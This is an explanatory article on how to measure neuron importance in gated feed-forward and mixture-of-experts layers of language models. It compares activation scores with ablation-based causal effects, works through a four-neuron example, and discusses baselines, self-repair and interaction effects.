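# Measuring neuron importance in gated feed-forward networks: activation versus contribution

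## How a gated feed-forward layer works and what a neuron in it is

Neuron importance is a measure of how much a single unit in a neural network affects what the network computes. Researchers rank neurons this way in large language models, the networks behind chatbots and coding agents. An engineer who prunes a model to make it cheaper to run needs to find the least important neurons, while a researcher who wants to explain a prediction, or edit the model so that it predicts something else, needs to find the most important ones. Two obvious measures to rank by are how strongly a neuron fires and how much it changes the computation that follows. These often differ in the gated layers that most current models use, because a neuron's activation there is the product of two separate signals, and in many models a third number multiplies that product.

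### The residual stream and the next token

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. At each token position it keeps a running vector of some thousands of numbers, called the residual stream. The model has two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between positions, while feed-forward layers, which contain the neurons, process each position separately. Each layer takes the current vector, usually normalised to a standard scale, computes a new vector from it and adds the result to the stream.

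Researchers say that a neuron "reads" from the stream and "writes" to it, and *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) uses these words in the usual sense. Reading means taking the dot product of the stream with a weight vector, which gives one number for how far the stream points in that vector's direction. Writing means adding a multiple of another vector to the stream.

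After the last layer, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which holds one direction for every token in the vocabulary. Each product is that token's logit, a raw score, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. In the 7-billion-parameter model of *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, the stream is 4,096 numbers wide and the matrix holds 250,624 directions. Only differences between logits affect the probabilities, so someone studying the choice between two tokens, such as "Paris" and "Rome", usually tracks one logit minus the other. This difference is the dot product of the final normalised vector with the vector obtained by subtracting the "Rome" direction from the "Paris" direction.

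### From one reading to two

In the transformers of 2017 (the transformer is the architecture behind nearly all of these models), a feed-forward layer had two weight matrices with a simple nonlinearity, ReLU, between them. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Each neuron took one dot product with the stream, applied ReLU to it, and scaled its output vector by the result. Later models replaced ReLU with smoother functions such as GELU, but each neuron still took only one dot product with the stream.

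The gated neuron takes two readings and multiplies them. Dauphin and colleagues had introduced gated linear units in 2016, and Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, put several versions of them into the transformer's feed-forward layer. The version that caught on is SwiGLU. In the notation that most people now use, it is

    FFN(x) = W_down( SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x )

Here x is the normalised residual stream, the three W's are weight matrices, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. SiLU is the function

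    SiLU(z) = z · σ(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

where σ is the sigmoid, a curve that rises from 0 to 1. (Shazeer's paper has the same function under the name Swish.) For large positive z, SiLU is close to z itself, and for large negative z it is close to zero. In between it dips slightly below zero, to about −0.28 at its lowest. The word "gate" is therefore a bit misleading. It suggests something that opens and closes, a number between 0 and 1, whereas this gate can grow without limit and can also come out mildly negative. GeGLU, the other common version, puts GELU in SiLU's place and is otherwise the same.

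The formula describes a whole layer at once, and to find the neurons one has to take it apart. Neuron i owns one row of W_gate, one row of W_up and one column of W_down. Its gate value is SiLU applied to the gate row's reading of x. Its up value is the up row's reading of x, with no nonlinearity. The activation is the gate value times the up value, and the column of W_down is the neuron's output vector. Multiplying a matrix by a vector means adding up the matrix's columns, each scaled by one entry of the vector, so the layer is exactly

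    FFN(x) = Σ_i a_i · w_i

with a_i the activation of neuron i and w_i its output vector. There is no approximation in this. The layer's output is a sum with one term per neuron, and every measure of importance starts from some part of that term or from what later layers do with it.

A neuron in a gated layer is usually taken to be the product of the gate and up values, though one could instead treat the gate as the neuron and the up value as a scaling factor. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, call the products "the layer's neurons" and treat the matching column of W_down as what each neuron writes. Gerstner and Schütze's neuron is the same unit with its three weight vectors. The terminology is less settled than the unit itself. *Prox* (2026), which is about skipping unneeded neurons to save computation, uses "activation" for each of the two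 factors and calls the product the "intermediate SwiGLU state". Two papers that rank neurons by "activation" may therefore be using different quantities.

The two readings can be quite separate. Gerstner and Schütze looked at the weights of 12 models and found many neurons whose gate and up vectors are close to orthogonal, so their geometry alone doesn't link a strong reading on one to a strong reading on the other. In many of these neurons, the two vectors still seemed to represent the same concept. They call this "double checking", meaning that the neuron fires strongly only if both readings are strong.

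Shazeer's evidence for multiplying was an experiment with a 12-layer model that learned to fill in missing stretches of text. A gated layer has three matrices where the old one had two, so Shazeer cut the number of neurons per layer from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the parameter count and the computation equal. After 524,288 training steps, the log-perplexity on held-out text (a measure of prediction error, lower being better) was 1.677 with ReLU and 1.679 with GELU. It was 1.636 with SwiGLU and 1.633 with GeGLU, a difference too small to mean much. A "bilinear" layer, which multiplies two linear readings of the input with no activation function, reached 1.648. So about 0.029 of SwiGLU's gain of 0.041 over ReLU came with the multiplication alone, which is also what makes a neuron's importance harder to measure. Shazeer offered no explanation for why the multiplication helps.

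### Which models have gated neurons

*Prox* calls SwiGLU the most widely adopted gated variant and names Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral as users. All six *K2-Horizon* models use it too. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, a survey of open models last updated in April 2026, Raschka counts the move from GELU to SwiGLU among the "minor refinements" since GPT-2 in 2019, though the change matters more for ranking neurons than for building models. Google's Gemma models are the main exception and use GeGLU. The configuration code for Gemma 4 on Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, has the gate, up and down projections with a GELU activation.

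Some of the largest open models have begun to put limits on the two factors. The Chinese company DeepSeek traced sudden jumps in its training loss to extreme values in the feed-forward layers. In training both versions of *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) it therefore clamped the up value to between −10 and 10 and capped the gate at 10. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, used ordinary SwiGLU in Kimi K2.6, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April, and then dropped it in the next model. The model card of *Kimi K3* lists a function called SiTU-GLU instead, and *GC-MoE K3* (2026), a paper on running that model efficiently, gives the formula. With g and u for the two plain readings, a neuron's activation is

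    [4 · tanh(g/4) · σ(g)] · [25 · tanh(u/25)]

Because tanh levels off at 1, the gate factor cannot exceed 4 and the up factor cannot exceed 25. A gate reading of 4 gives a gate value of 3.93 under SiLU and 2.99 under this formula. Both companies' limits keep every activation between −100 and 100.

Some current models still use single-input neurons. The Nemotron-3 architecture uses squared ReLU, which sets its one input to zero if it is negative and squares it otherwise. *Training nGPT* (2026) compared squared ReLU with SwiGLU at sizes up to 30 billion parameters. SwiGLU had a lower training loss, by a margin that grew with scale to about 1%, but ran up to 5% slower. The paper recommends SwiGLU as the default for its own model design, so future models may stop using single-input neurons.

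### Mixture-of-experts layers

Many large open models use mixture-of-experts layers, in which the feed-forward layer is split into many smaller networks, called experts, and only a few of them run for each token. Each expert is a gated feed-forward network of the kind just described, with its own three matrices and its own neurons.

A small extra component, the router, picks the experts. It multiplies the stream by a matrix with one row per expert and turns each result into a score. The layer keeps the k experts with the highest scores and skips the others. In the usual design it then divides the kept scores by their sum, which gives the routing weights. Suppose four experts score 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, and k is 2. The first two run, with routing weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Many models also have shared experts, which run for every token whatever the router computes. The layer's output is

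    MoE(x) = Σ_s f_s(x) + Σ_e r_e · f_e(x)

where s runs over the shared experts, e over the k selected ones, f is an expert's output and r_e is a routing weight. Writing each selected expert as a sum over its neurons gives terms of the form r_e · a_i · w_i. Three numbers now multiply the output vector: the routing weight, the gate value and the up value.

Models score experts differently. According to *GC-MoE K3*, the router in Kimi K3 adds a correction to each expert's score before choosing the top 16, but computes the weights from the uncorrected scores. If the third expert in the example had a correction of 0.4 and the others had none, it would displace the second, and the weights would be 0.75 and 0.25. An expert with a low routing weight may therefore have been chosen because of its correction. DeepSeek-V4 uses a different score function, and its first three mixture-of-experts layers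 choose experts by a fixed, unlearned rule based on the token's identity.

Designs have moved towards more and smaller experts. Mixtral, an early open model of this type, had eight experts per layer and ran two of them. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the change to the tendency of a few large experts to learn the same common skills. Current models have many more experts per layer. The counts below for Qwen3, Gemma 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss come from *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026), and the rest come from the developers' documents.

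| Model | Gated function | Routed experts per layer | Selected per token | Shared experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | SwiGLU, clamped | 32 | 4 | none |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | SwiGLU | 128 | 8 | none |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | GeGLU | 128 | 8 | 1 |
| K2-Horizon 375B-A23B | SwiGLU | 192 | 8 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | SwiGLU, clamped | 384 | 6 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | SiTU-GLU | 896 | 16 | 2 |

The largest *K2-Horizon* model has 61 layers. All but the first three are mixture-of-experts layers, with 1,792 neurons in each expert. The model has about 20 million neurons in total, of which just under a million run for any one token.

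In several of these models, the simple sum goes through an extra step before it reaches the residual stream. Gemma 4 normalises after its sublayers as well as before them, according to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026) shows that this normalisation divides the weighted sum of Gemma's experts by a number that depends on all the selected experts together, so changing one expert rescales the others' contributions. Kimi K3's routed experts work in a compressed space half as wide as the stream, so the model has to map an output vector back to full width before it is a direction in the stream.

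The newest designs also change the residual stream. DeepSeek-V4 keeps four parallel copies of it, mixes them at every layer and distributes each layer's output among them with weights that depend on the input. Kimi K3 does not widen the stream, but it uses attention scores to weight the connections between layers, as Raschka explains in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. A neuron is still the same thing in these designs, but its activation times its output vector is only its term in the layer's own sum, and the stream receives a transformed version of that term.

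### A layer with four neurons

The measures can give different results even in a layer small enough to work through by hand. The example is an ordinary SwiGLU layer with four neurons, A to D, and no experts. Only two coordinates of the residual stream matter for what follows, and both are zero before the layer runs. The gate and up weights read from other coordinates, so the table lists the resulting values directly. The "gate pre-activation" is the gate's value before SiLU.

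| Neuron | Gate pre-activation | Up value | Output vector | Gate value | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.1 | (1, 0) | 3.93 | 0.39 |
| B | 2 | 2 | (0.1, 0) | 1.76 | 3.52 |
| C | 1 | 1 | (3, 0) | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| D | −1 | −5 | (0, 2) | −0.27 | 1.34 |

The last two columns are calculated from the others. For A, SiLU(4) is 4 times 0.982, or 3.93, and multiplying by the up value of 0.1 gives 0.39. A therefore has the smallest activation despite having by far the largest gate value. D's activation is positive because both its factors are negative.

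The logit difference between the two tokens of interest is the first coordinate of the final residual stream. The example omits the final normalisation to keep the numbers simple. One more neuron, which is ungated, comes between this layer and the output. It reads the second coordinate, x2, and adds max(0, x2 − 1) to the first. Anything that pushes x2 above 1 therefore affects the logit difference indirectly, through this neuron.

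The sum of activation times output vector over the four neurons is (2.94, 2.69). With the second coordinate at 2.69, the later neuron adds 1.69 to the first, giving a logit difference of 4.63.

The gate values and the activations rank neurons A, B, C and D in different orders. The neurons' output vectors also differ thirtyfold in length, and D's has a zero first coordinate. We can check a ranking by ablation, which means replacing a neuron's or an expert's value with a baseline, such as zero or its mean, and running the rest of the model. But ablating millions of neurons one at a time is slow, so people prefer to compute a score from quantities like those in the table. The question is which score measures how much a neuron matters.

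## What it means for a neuron to have causal influence

A neuron has causal influence on a prediction if changing its activation changes the prediction. To measure it by ablation, researchers record some metric, such as the logit difference, before and after fixing the neuron's activation at a baseline value b, and subtract:

    effect of neuron i on input x = m(x) − m(x; a_i ← b)

Here m(x) is the metric in the intact model and m(x; a_i ← b) is the metric in the ablated one. A positive effect means the neuron was raising the metric. If the metric is a loss, people usually reverse the subtraction so that a positive effect still means the neuron helped. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) does this. It also measures the loss against the intact model's predictions rather than the correct answers, so a neuron that helps the model make a mistake still counts as important.

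A neuron's effect on one input helps explain one prediction. Someone pruning a model cares about many inputs and so averages over a dataset, which can hide large effects. A neuron that raises the logit difference by 2 on half the inputs and lowers it by 2 on the other half has an average effect of zero, though its average absolute effect is 2. Averaging also dilutes the effect of a neuron that matters a great deal but rarely. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found this problem with attention heads, the parallel units of an attention layer. Each head had a sizeable direct effect on only a few tokens, so for many of their results they kept just the 2% of tokens where that effect was largest.

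The same formula works for a set of neurons if the researcher fixes all of their activations at once. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) did this in six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each of 46 tasks, it replaced the activations of the 0.1% of feed-forward neurons ranked highest by a gradient-based estimate with those from an altered version of the problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on other tasks of the same kind (two language tasks, say), compared with 2.5% on tasks of a different kind. This is good evidence that the sets matter, but it doesn't show which neurons in a set are responsible for the drop.

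### Direct and total effects

The formula gives the total effect, which includes changes in the outputs of later layers. The direct effect excludes these changes by holding the outputs of all later layers at their values from the intact run, so that only the neuron's own write to the residual stream changes. If the final normalisation is also held fixed, the direct effect on a logit is the change in activation times the dot product of the neuron's output vector with that token's unembedding direction.

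In the four-neuron layer, zero ablation gives these results:

| Neuron | Activation | Direct effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| B | 3.52 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.73 | 2.19 | 2.19 |
| D | 1.34 | 0 | 1.69 |

D has no direct effect on the logit difference, because D writes only to the second coordinate and the logit difference is the first. But removing D leaves the later neuron with no signal to pass on, which lowers the logit difference from 4.63 to 2.94. Ranked by total effect, the neurons are C, D, A, B. Neither gate values nor activations give this order, and B has by far the largest activation despite having the smallest total effect.

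Papers sometimes use different terms for the same effect. In causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that many researchers borrow from, the "total effect" is the effect of changing the model's input, and an "indirect effect" is the part of that effect that passes through one component. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) uses the terms this way. A neuron's total effect in an ablation study can therefore appear as an indirect effect in a mediation study.

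### The choice of baseline

There are several candidates for the baseline value, and each answers a different question.

| Baseline | Replacement value | What the effect measures |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | The loss if the neuron writes nothing |
| Mean | The neuron's average over a dataset | The loss if the neuron writes the same typical amount on every input |
| Resampled | Its activation on another input, chosen at random | The damage if the neuron responds to the wrong input |
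| Counterfactual | Its activation on a matched input that differs in one relevant respect | How far the prediction depends on that difference through this neuron |
| Optimal | The constant that keeps the ablated model's average loss lowest | The least the model could lose without the neuron's information about the input |

Suppose that C's mean activation over the dataset is 0.7. Its activation on this input is 0.73, so mean ablation lowers the logit difference by only 3 × 0.03, or 0.09, whereas zero ablation lowered it by 2.19. If the other three neurons average close to zero, their scores barely change, and C drops from first place to last. Both scores for C are correct. C adds about 2.1 to the logit difference on a typical input, so deleting it would do real damage, though deleting it and adding its average write back as a constant would be nearly harmless. A researcher who wants to know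 why the model preferred "Paris" on this particular input can more or less ignore C.

Resampling has a different effect on each draw. A replacement value of 0.2 lowers the logit difference by 1.59, and a value of 1.2 raises it by 1.41. Over many draws, the average effect matches the mean-ablation result as long as everything downstream is linear. But both changes usually increase a loss measured against the model's original predictions, so resampling tends to look more destructive than mean ablation.

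Li and Janson distinguish two ways that replacing an activation can do damage. It deletes the information the activation carried about the input, which is the damage a measure of importance should pick up. It can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. The replacement may make the model treat the input as a different one, or it may give later layers a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Optimal ablation uses the constant that does the least damage, and this keeps spoofing as low as a replacement that ignores the input can. A value drawn at random without regard to the input is a mixture of constants, none of which does less damage than the best one. Any extra damage from zero, mean or resample ablation is therefore due to spoofing.

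They compared the methods on GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, using unfinished sentences about two people. In one, Mary and John visit a shop, Mary hands an apple to someone, and the model should complete the sentence with "John". For the median component, the damage under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the damage under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. So most of the damage measured with the usual baselines came from confusion that the ablation itself introduced. The components were attention heads and whole feed-forward layers. A single neuron contributes far less, so the percentages may well be different for neurons. The methods also ranked the components differently. The rank correlation with counterfactual ablation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation and only 0.590 for zero ablation.

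No formula gives the best constant for optimal ablation, so Li and Janson searched for it by gradient descent, which would be slow to repeat separately for millions of neurons. Optimal ablation also assigns little importance to a neuron like C, whose main use is a nearly constant write that another constant can replace.

The usual objection to zero ablation is that zero may lie outside the neuron's normal range. Rushing and Nanda warn that any ablation can produce internal states that no input would produce, and that zeroing disturbs the length of the residual stream the most. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama plotted the activations of individual units inside attention layers in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024). Most units had a distribution centred on zero, but a minority did not, and one had two peaks, neither at zero. They then ablated a random half of these units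 in Mistral 7B. Next-token accuracy fell from 60.1% to 51.3% when they replaced each unit's activation with its most common value, to 49.7% with the mean and to 48.0% with zero. Resampling activations from randomly generated inputs reduced accuracy much further, to 27.0% or below.

That evidence suggests zero is a slightly worse baseline than the mean, though it comes from attention units, which have no gate. A gated feed-forward neuron has an activation of zero whenever either of its factors is zero, so zero is not an unnatural value, but it may be rare for a particular neuron on the inputs under study. Han and colleagues got similar results whether they ablated neurons to zero or to the mean, so the choice seems to matter less for broad comparisons between large sets of neurons than for ranking individual neurons.

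### Self-repair

The total effect of ablating a single neuron can be small even when its direct effect is large. Suppose the later layer in the worked example has one more neuron, a backup, which adds max(0, 2 − x1) to the first coordinate, x1. In the intact model, x1 is 2.94 and the backup adds nothing. With C zeroed, x1 drops to 0.75 and the backup adds 1.25. C's total effect is now 0.94, although its direct effect is still 2.19. Ablating the backup alone changes nothing, but ablating both neurons lowers x1 by 2.19, more than twice the sum of their separate effects.

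Researchers call this self-repair. They first saw it in the attention heads of GPT-2 small, on the two-name task that Li and Janson also used. Three "name mover" heads copy the correct name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that ablating all three changes the logit margin between the right and wrong names by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating the three heads and the eight backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. McGrath and colleagues (2023) removed whole layers from a larger model, found that later layers also compensated, and named this the Hydra effect.

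Rushing and Nanda then looked for self-repair in ordinary text instead of one narrow task. They defined it as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 directly and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They resampled each head of the open research model Pythia-1B over a million tokens and found self-repair in many heads. The repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the logit rose above its original value.

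The final normalisation is one reason that removing a head can lower the correct logit by less than the head contributed. Suppose that the logit is 10 and a head contributes 0.5 of it. Removing the head leaves 9.5, but it also tends to shorten the residual stream, and normalisation then scales up whatever remains. If it scales everything up by 2%, the logit ends at 9.69, so it falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no later component has changed what it does. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect.

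Another cause was neurons in the last feed-forward layer that partly cancel an earlier head's output. Removing the head also stops the cancelling, a mechanism they call anti-erasure. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 gated neurons per layer, the neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. The top neuron usually differed between prompts, at least in the smaller model where they checked.

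Any score computed from the intact model can miss backups. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect as a component that does nothing. All three are zero for the backup in the worked example. To find backups, they remove a known set of components and rank the others by how much their ablation effects grow. This ranked a documented backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model. But the method requires knowing which components to remove. When they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, which is worse than chance.

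### Why effects do not add up

Backups make the effect of a set larger than the sum of its neurons' individual effects, but a set's effect can also be smaller than that sum. Suppose two neurons replace D, and each raises x2 by 0.8. Together they bring it to 1.6, and the later neuron adds 0.6 to the logit difference. Removing either of the two drops x2 below the threshold of 1, so each has an effect of 0.6. Removing both also lowers the logit difference by 0.6, which is less than the 1.2 their individual effects add up to.

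Vaidyanathan and colleagues give the general rule. The effect of ablating a set is the sum of the single effects plus an interaction term for every pair, every triple and so on up to the whole set. For a pair, the interaction is simply what is left over:

    interaction(i, j) = effect({i, j}) − effect(i) − effect(j)

A set of 20 neurons has over a million interaction terms, and single ablations measure none of them. In GPT-2 small, replacing the outputs of all 144 attention heads with those from a prompt with different names reduced performance on indirect object identification less than replacing only the outputs of the 26 heads that researchers had identified as the circuit for that task.

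A neuron's effect also depends on which run the researcher starts from. The researcher can start with the original input and replace a component's activation with its value on an altered input, or start with the altered input and restore the original activation. With the two neurons that each add 0.8, breaking one lowers the output by 0.6, but restoring one when both are missing adds nothing. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads both ways. The rankings were almost identical (correlation 0.996) on a grammar task whose paired prompts differ in a single word. When the prompts differed more, the correlation fell as low as 0.15, for the task with two names in GPT-2 medium.

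They also show that the gap between the two measurements is at most the product of three things: the change in the component's output, the change in everything that bypasses it, and the curvature of the later layers. Matched prompts that differ very little therefore give more stable measurements. A single neuron's small write limits the gap, but it also makes the neuron's effect small, so the gap can still be large relative to the effect.

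### Every ablation as a dose

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) disputes the usual reading of self-repair. Rushing and Nanda had thought a single mechanism unlikely, and the word "backup" suggests a component that switches on when another fails. Ahmad and colleagues argue that most of the compensation is always present. Deleting a component only allows a comparison of the network with and without it, which is not enough to distinguish a switch from a steady response.

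If the backup in the worked example were replaced with a neuron that always subtracts 40% of x1, that neuron would subtract 1.18 in the intact model and 0.30 with C zeroed. C's total effect would then be 1.32 instead of 2.19. This 0.88 reduction can look like repair even though the neuron follows the same rule in both runs. Testing intermediate values of C would distinguish the two cases, because this neuron's output would change in a straight line, while the backup's would stay at zero and then start to rise.

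Ahmad and colleagues tried intermediate values in the instruction-tuned versions of four models with gated neurons: Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Each model judged whether factual statements were true or false, and the metric was the logit margin between the right and wrong verdicts. Each statement was paired with a copy in which one fact was altered. They used only pairs in which the model judged both statements correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs per model.

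They first found the neurons that mattered most for the verdict, which they call the core. It was a single neuron in Llama and two in each of the other models. Giving the core its activation from the partner statement removed between 52.7% and 56.6% of the margin. They then set the core to a range of values and expressed each as a dose. If the core neuron's activation is a on the statement and a′ on its partner, then fixing it at v gives a dose of

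    λ = (2v − a − a′) / (a − a′)

The dose is 1 when the neuron keeps its own value, −1 when it takes its partner's, and 0 halfway between, where it no longer distinguishes the two.

Every standard ablation corresponds to a dose on this scale, often a surprising one. If a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, zero ablation gives the true statement a dose of −2, well past a full reversal. It gives the false statement a dose of +2, which exaggerates the signal the experimenter meant to remove. Mean ablation is neutral on average if the dataset is balanced, but not for each pair. If the mean is 2 and a pair has activations of 2.6 and 2.4, the dose for the statement with 2.6 is −5. In the real data, mean ablation reached doses as large as 5.1. Resampling from the same task usually gave a dose near +1 or −1, depending on whether the random statement was true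 or false.

Next came the components downstream of the core. The candidates were neurons and other directions in the weights whose output promotes or suppresses words about truth and falsity, and Ahmad and colleagues chose them from the weights alone, before running any doses. At each dose they replaced a candidate's activation with the one it would have on the partner statement, with the core dosed there in mirror image, and recorded how much of the margin disappeared. They call this the candidate's contribution, E, and found that it followed a straight line:

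    E(λ) = own + γ·λ

The slope γ measures the candidate's coupling to the core, and "own" is its contribution at a dose of zero. Of 81 candidates that the core could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 16 were "relays", which pass on the core's signal. The other 52 were "counterweights", which have a negative slope because they oppose the core, and oppose it less as its signal weakens. One counterweight in Qwen lowered the margin by 5.7 in the intact model (summed over a true and a false statement) and by about 1.0 when the core took its partner's values. At more extreme doses, it began to support the verdict.

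The lines came from doses of 1, 0 and −1. When tested at doses of 0.5 and −0.5, they missed by a median of 9% of each candidate's range and explained between 65% and 91% of the variance, depending on the model. The size of the slope correlated with how closely the core's output vector matched the directions that the candidate reads (0.55 to 0.82 by model). Changes in the final normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the compensation in the cases checked, but this result applies only to swapped activations, not to deletions. On the name task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed a straight line, and all seven were counterweights.

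This is strong evidence that much apparent self-repair is a steady response, at least on this task, but it is weaker evidence for a general law. The study covers one kind of verdict at one token position, the excess of counterweights over relays is specific to a hand-chosen group of candidates, and the straight lines bend beyond a dose of −1. The paper acknowledges that a component with no coupling in the intact model that becomes active under ablation would refute its account, and that it cannot rule out such components elsewhere. Gong and colleagues' dormant backups would be such components if they are truly dormant. But a component can also look dormant because its own contribution and its coupling cancel in the intact model, so a single-ablation effect near zero doesn't establish that it is dormant.

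Whichever account is right, an ablation effect accurately measures what one intervention did. But with the standard baselines, the strength of that intervention varies from input to input, and the experimenter doesn't choose it. When neurons are ranked by ablation effect, two scores may therefore differ because the interventions had different strengths.

### Information without influence

A neuron can carry information without affecting the model's output. If the later neuron were missing from the worked example, D's activations and correlations would be unchanged, but its effect on the logit difference would fall from 1.69 to zero. Conversely, if C's activation stays close to 0.7 whatever the input, it carries almost no information, yet zeroing it does more damage than zeroing any other neuron.

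In the verdict experiments, Ahmad and colleagues' candidate neurons all promoted words about truth or falsity, but many of them had no measurable effect in the intact model or pushed against the verdict. One Gemma neuron, whose output vector promotes the word "wrong", worked against the correct verdict on both false and true statements. Correlation can still be a useful lead. Ahmad and colleagues first noticed their core neurons because these neurons' activations differed most sharply between true and false statements, and the interventions then confirmed that the verdict depended on these neurons.

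## Activation as a measure of importance

An ordinary forward pass computes every neuron's activation, so researchers can record the activations and rank the neurons without ablating any. Three common scores are the average size of a neuron's activation, how often it fires, and how much its activation differs between two sets of prompts.

### Three activation scores

Mean absolute activation averages the size of the activation over T token positions:

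    M_i = (1/T) Σ_t |a_i,t|

The absolute value is needed because a gated neuron's activation can be negative. Without it, a neuron that alternates between 3 and −3 would average zero. In *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026) computed this average in four Qwen2.5 models specialised for mathematics or code. They averaged over the tokens of each prompt and then over prompts, so each prompt counted equally regardless of length.

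They then turned the averages into a difference score. For the mathematics models, the target prompts were school mathematics problems, and the "distractors" were reading-comprehension questions and everyday dialogue. The score is

    S_i = (M_i on target prompts − M_i on distractors) / σ_i

where σ_i is the standard deviation of the neuron's prompt averages over all the prompts. Deleting the lowest-scoring 10% of neurons from every layer lowered the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model's accuracy from 94.5% to 92.2%, and deleting 35% lowered it to 57.9%. Deleting the highest-scoring 10% instead destroyed the models' performance on their target tasks, while the distractor tasks suffered much less. Random deletion did more harm to the target task than deleting low scorers.

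That is good evidence that the score separates useful sets of neurons from less useful ones, but it measures specialisation and can be low for neurons that a task needs. As Siam and colleagues point out, a neuron that averages 0.5 on the target and 0.8 on distractors can get the same score as one that averages 0.1 and 0.4. This may be part of why deleting just the lowest-scoring 5% lowered the smaller code model's score from 62.8% to 47.6%. The score also doesn't reflect changes of sign, so a neuron that goes from 2 on the target to −2 on distractors scores zero even though it writes the opposite vector.

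Firing frequency is the share of positions at which a neuron is "on", usually meaning above zero:

    F_i = (number of positions where neuron i is above zero) / T

Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026), in *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, computed activation frequency from the gate value instead of the product of the gate and up values. SiLU is positive exactly when its input is positive, so their count depends only on the sign of that input, not on its size or the up value. They used three models that identify a speaker's emotion from speech, and computed a separate frequency for each emotion. They then zeroed the gate values of the 0.5% of neurons that scored highest for one emotion, which reduces those neurons' output to zero.

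Silencing the neurons that fired most often on one emotion lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy by 7.6 points on that emotion and 7.3 on the others. In Audio Flamingo 3 the drops were 34.6 and 35.3 points, and in Kimi-Audio accuracy changed by less than a point either way. In the first two models, then, firing frequency picked out neurons that mattered for every emotion. A difference score was much better at finding neurons specific to one emotion. When Zhao and colleagues ranked neurons by how far their frequency on one emotion departed from their average across emotions, silencing the top 0.5% lowered accuracy on that emotion by 13 to 15 points and changed accuracy on the others by an average of 2 points or less. Someone looking for the neurons behind a particular behaviour therefore needs to compare how often neurons fire across behaviours, since those that fire most often may fire on everything.

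### Why a small activation should mean a small effect

The argument for activation rests on several premises. The most secure is that a neuron with zero activation has no effect, which is exactly true because its term in the layer's sum is then zero.

Treating small activations as unimportant also assumes that the output vectors don't differ too much in length. Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues (2024), in *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models*, concede that a small activation can have a large effect if the weights it multiplies are large. They ignore the weights anyway, because ranking by activation size alone works well in their tests.

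The argument also depends on later layers responding about equally to writes of equal size. In the four-neuron example, C writes a vector of length 2.19 and has a total effect of 2.19. D writes a longer vector, of length 2.69, but has a total effect of only 1.69, because the later neuron that passes on its write subtracts 1 first.

A final premise is that a few activations are much larger than the rest, since otherwise there would be no natural place to draw the line. This one is well supported. In Llama-3-8B, Liu and colleagues found that the activations entering the down projection have a sharp peak at zero and long tails, close to a Laplace distribution. If the distribution were exactly Laplace, then discarding the smallest share p of the activations would keep this fraction of their total squared size:

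    q(p) = (1 − p)/2 · (L² + 2L + 2),  where L = −ln(1 − p)

*Prox* calculates that, for p = 0.7, the largest 30% of activations would hold 87.9% of the total, compared with 78.3% under a normal distribution.

Activation is attractive in practice because it takes little compute to measure. One forward pass gives a score for every neuron, whereas ablation needs a separate pass for each. The researcher also doesn't have to choose a token or a metric, but this means that the ranking can't depend on the question. The same neurons rank highest whether the researcher asks why the model preferred "Paris" to "Rome" or why it preferred "Paris" to "banana".

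Recent tests suggest that a model's performance depends mostly on its strongest activations. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. On each forward pass, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's selected experts and ablated the other 92.2%, leaving the shared expert untouched. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

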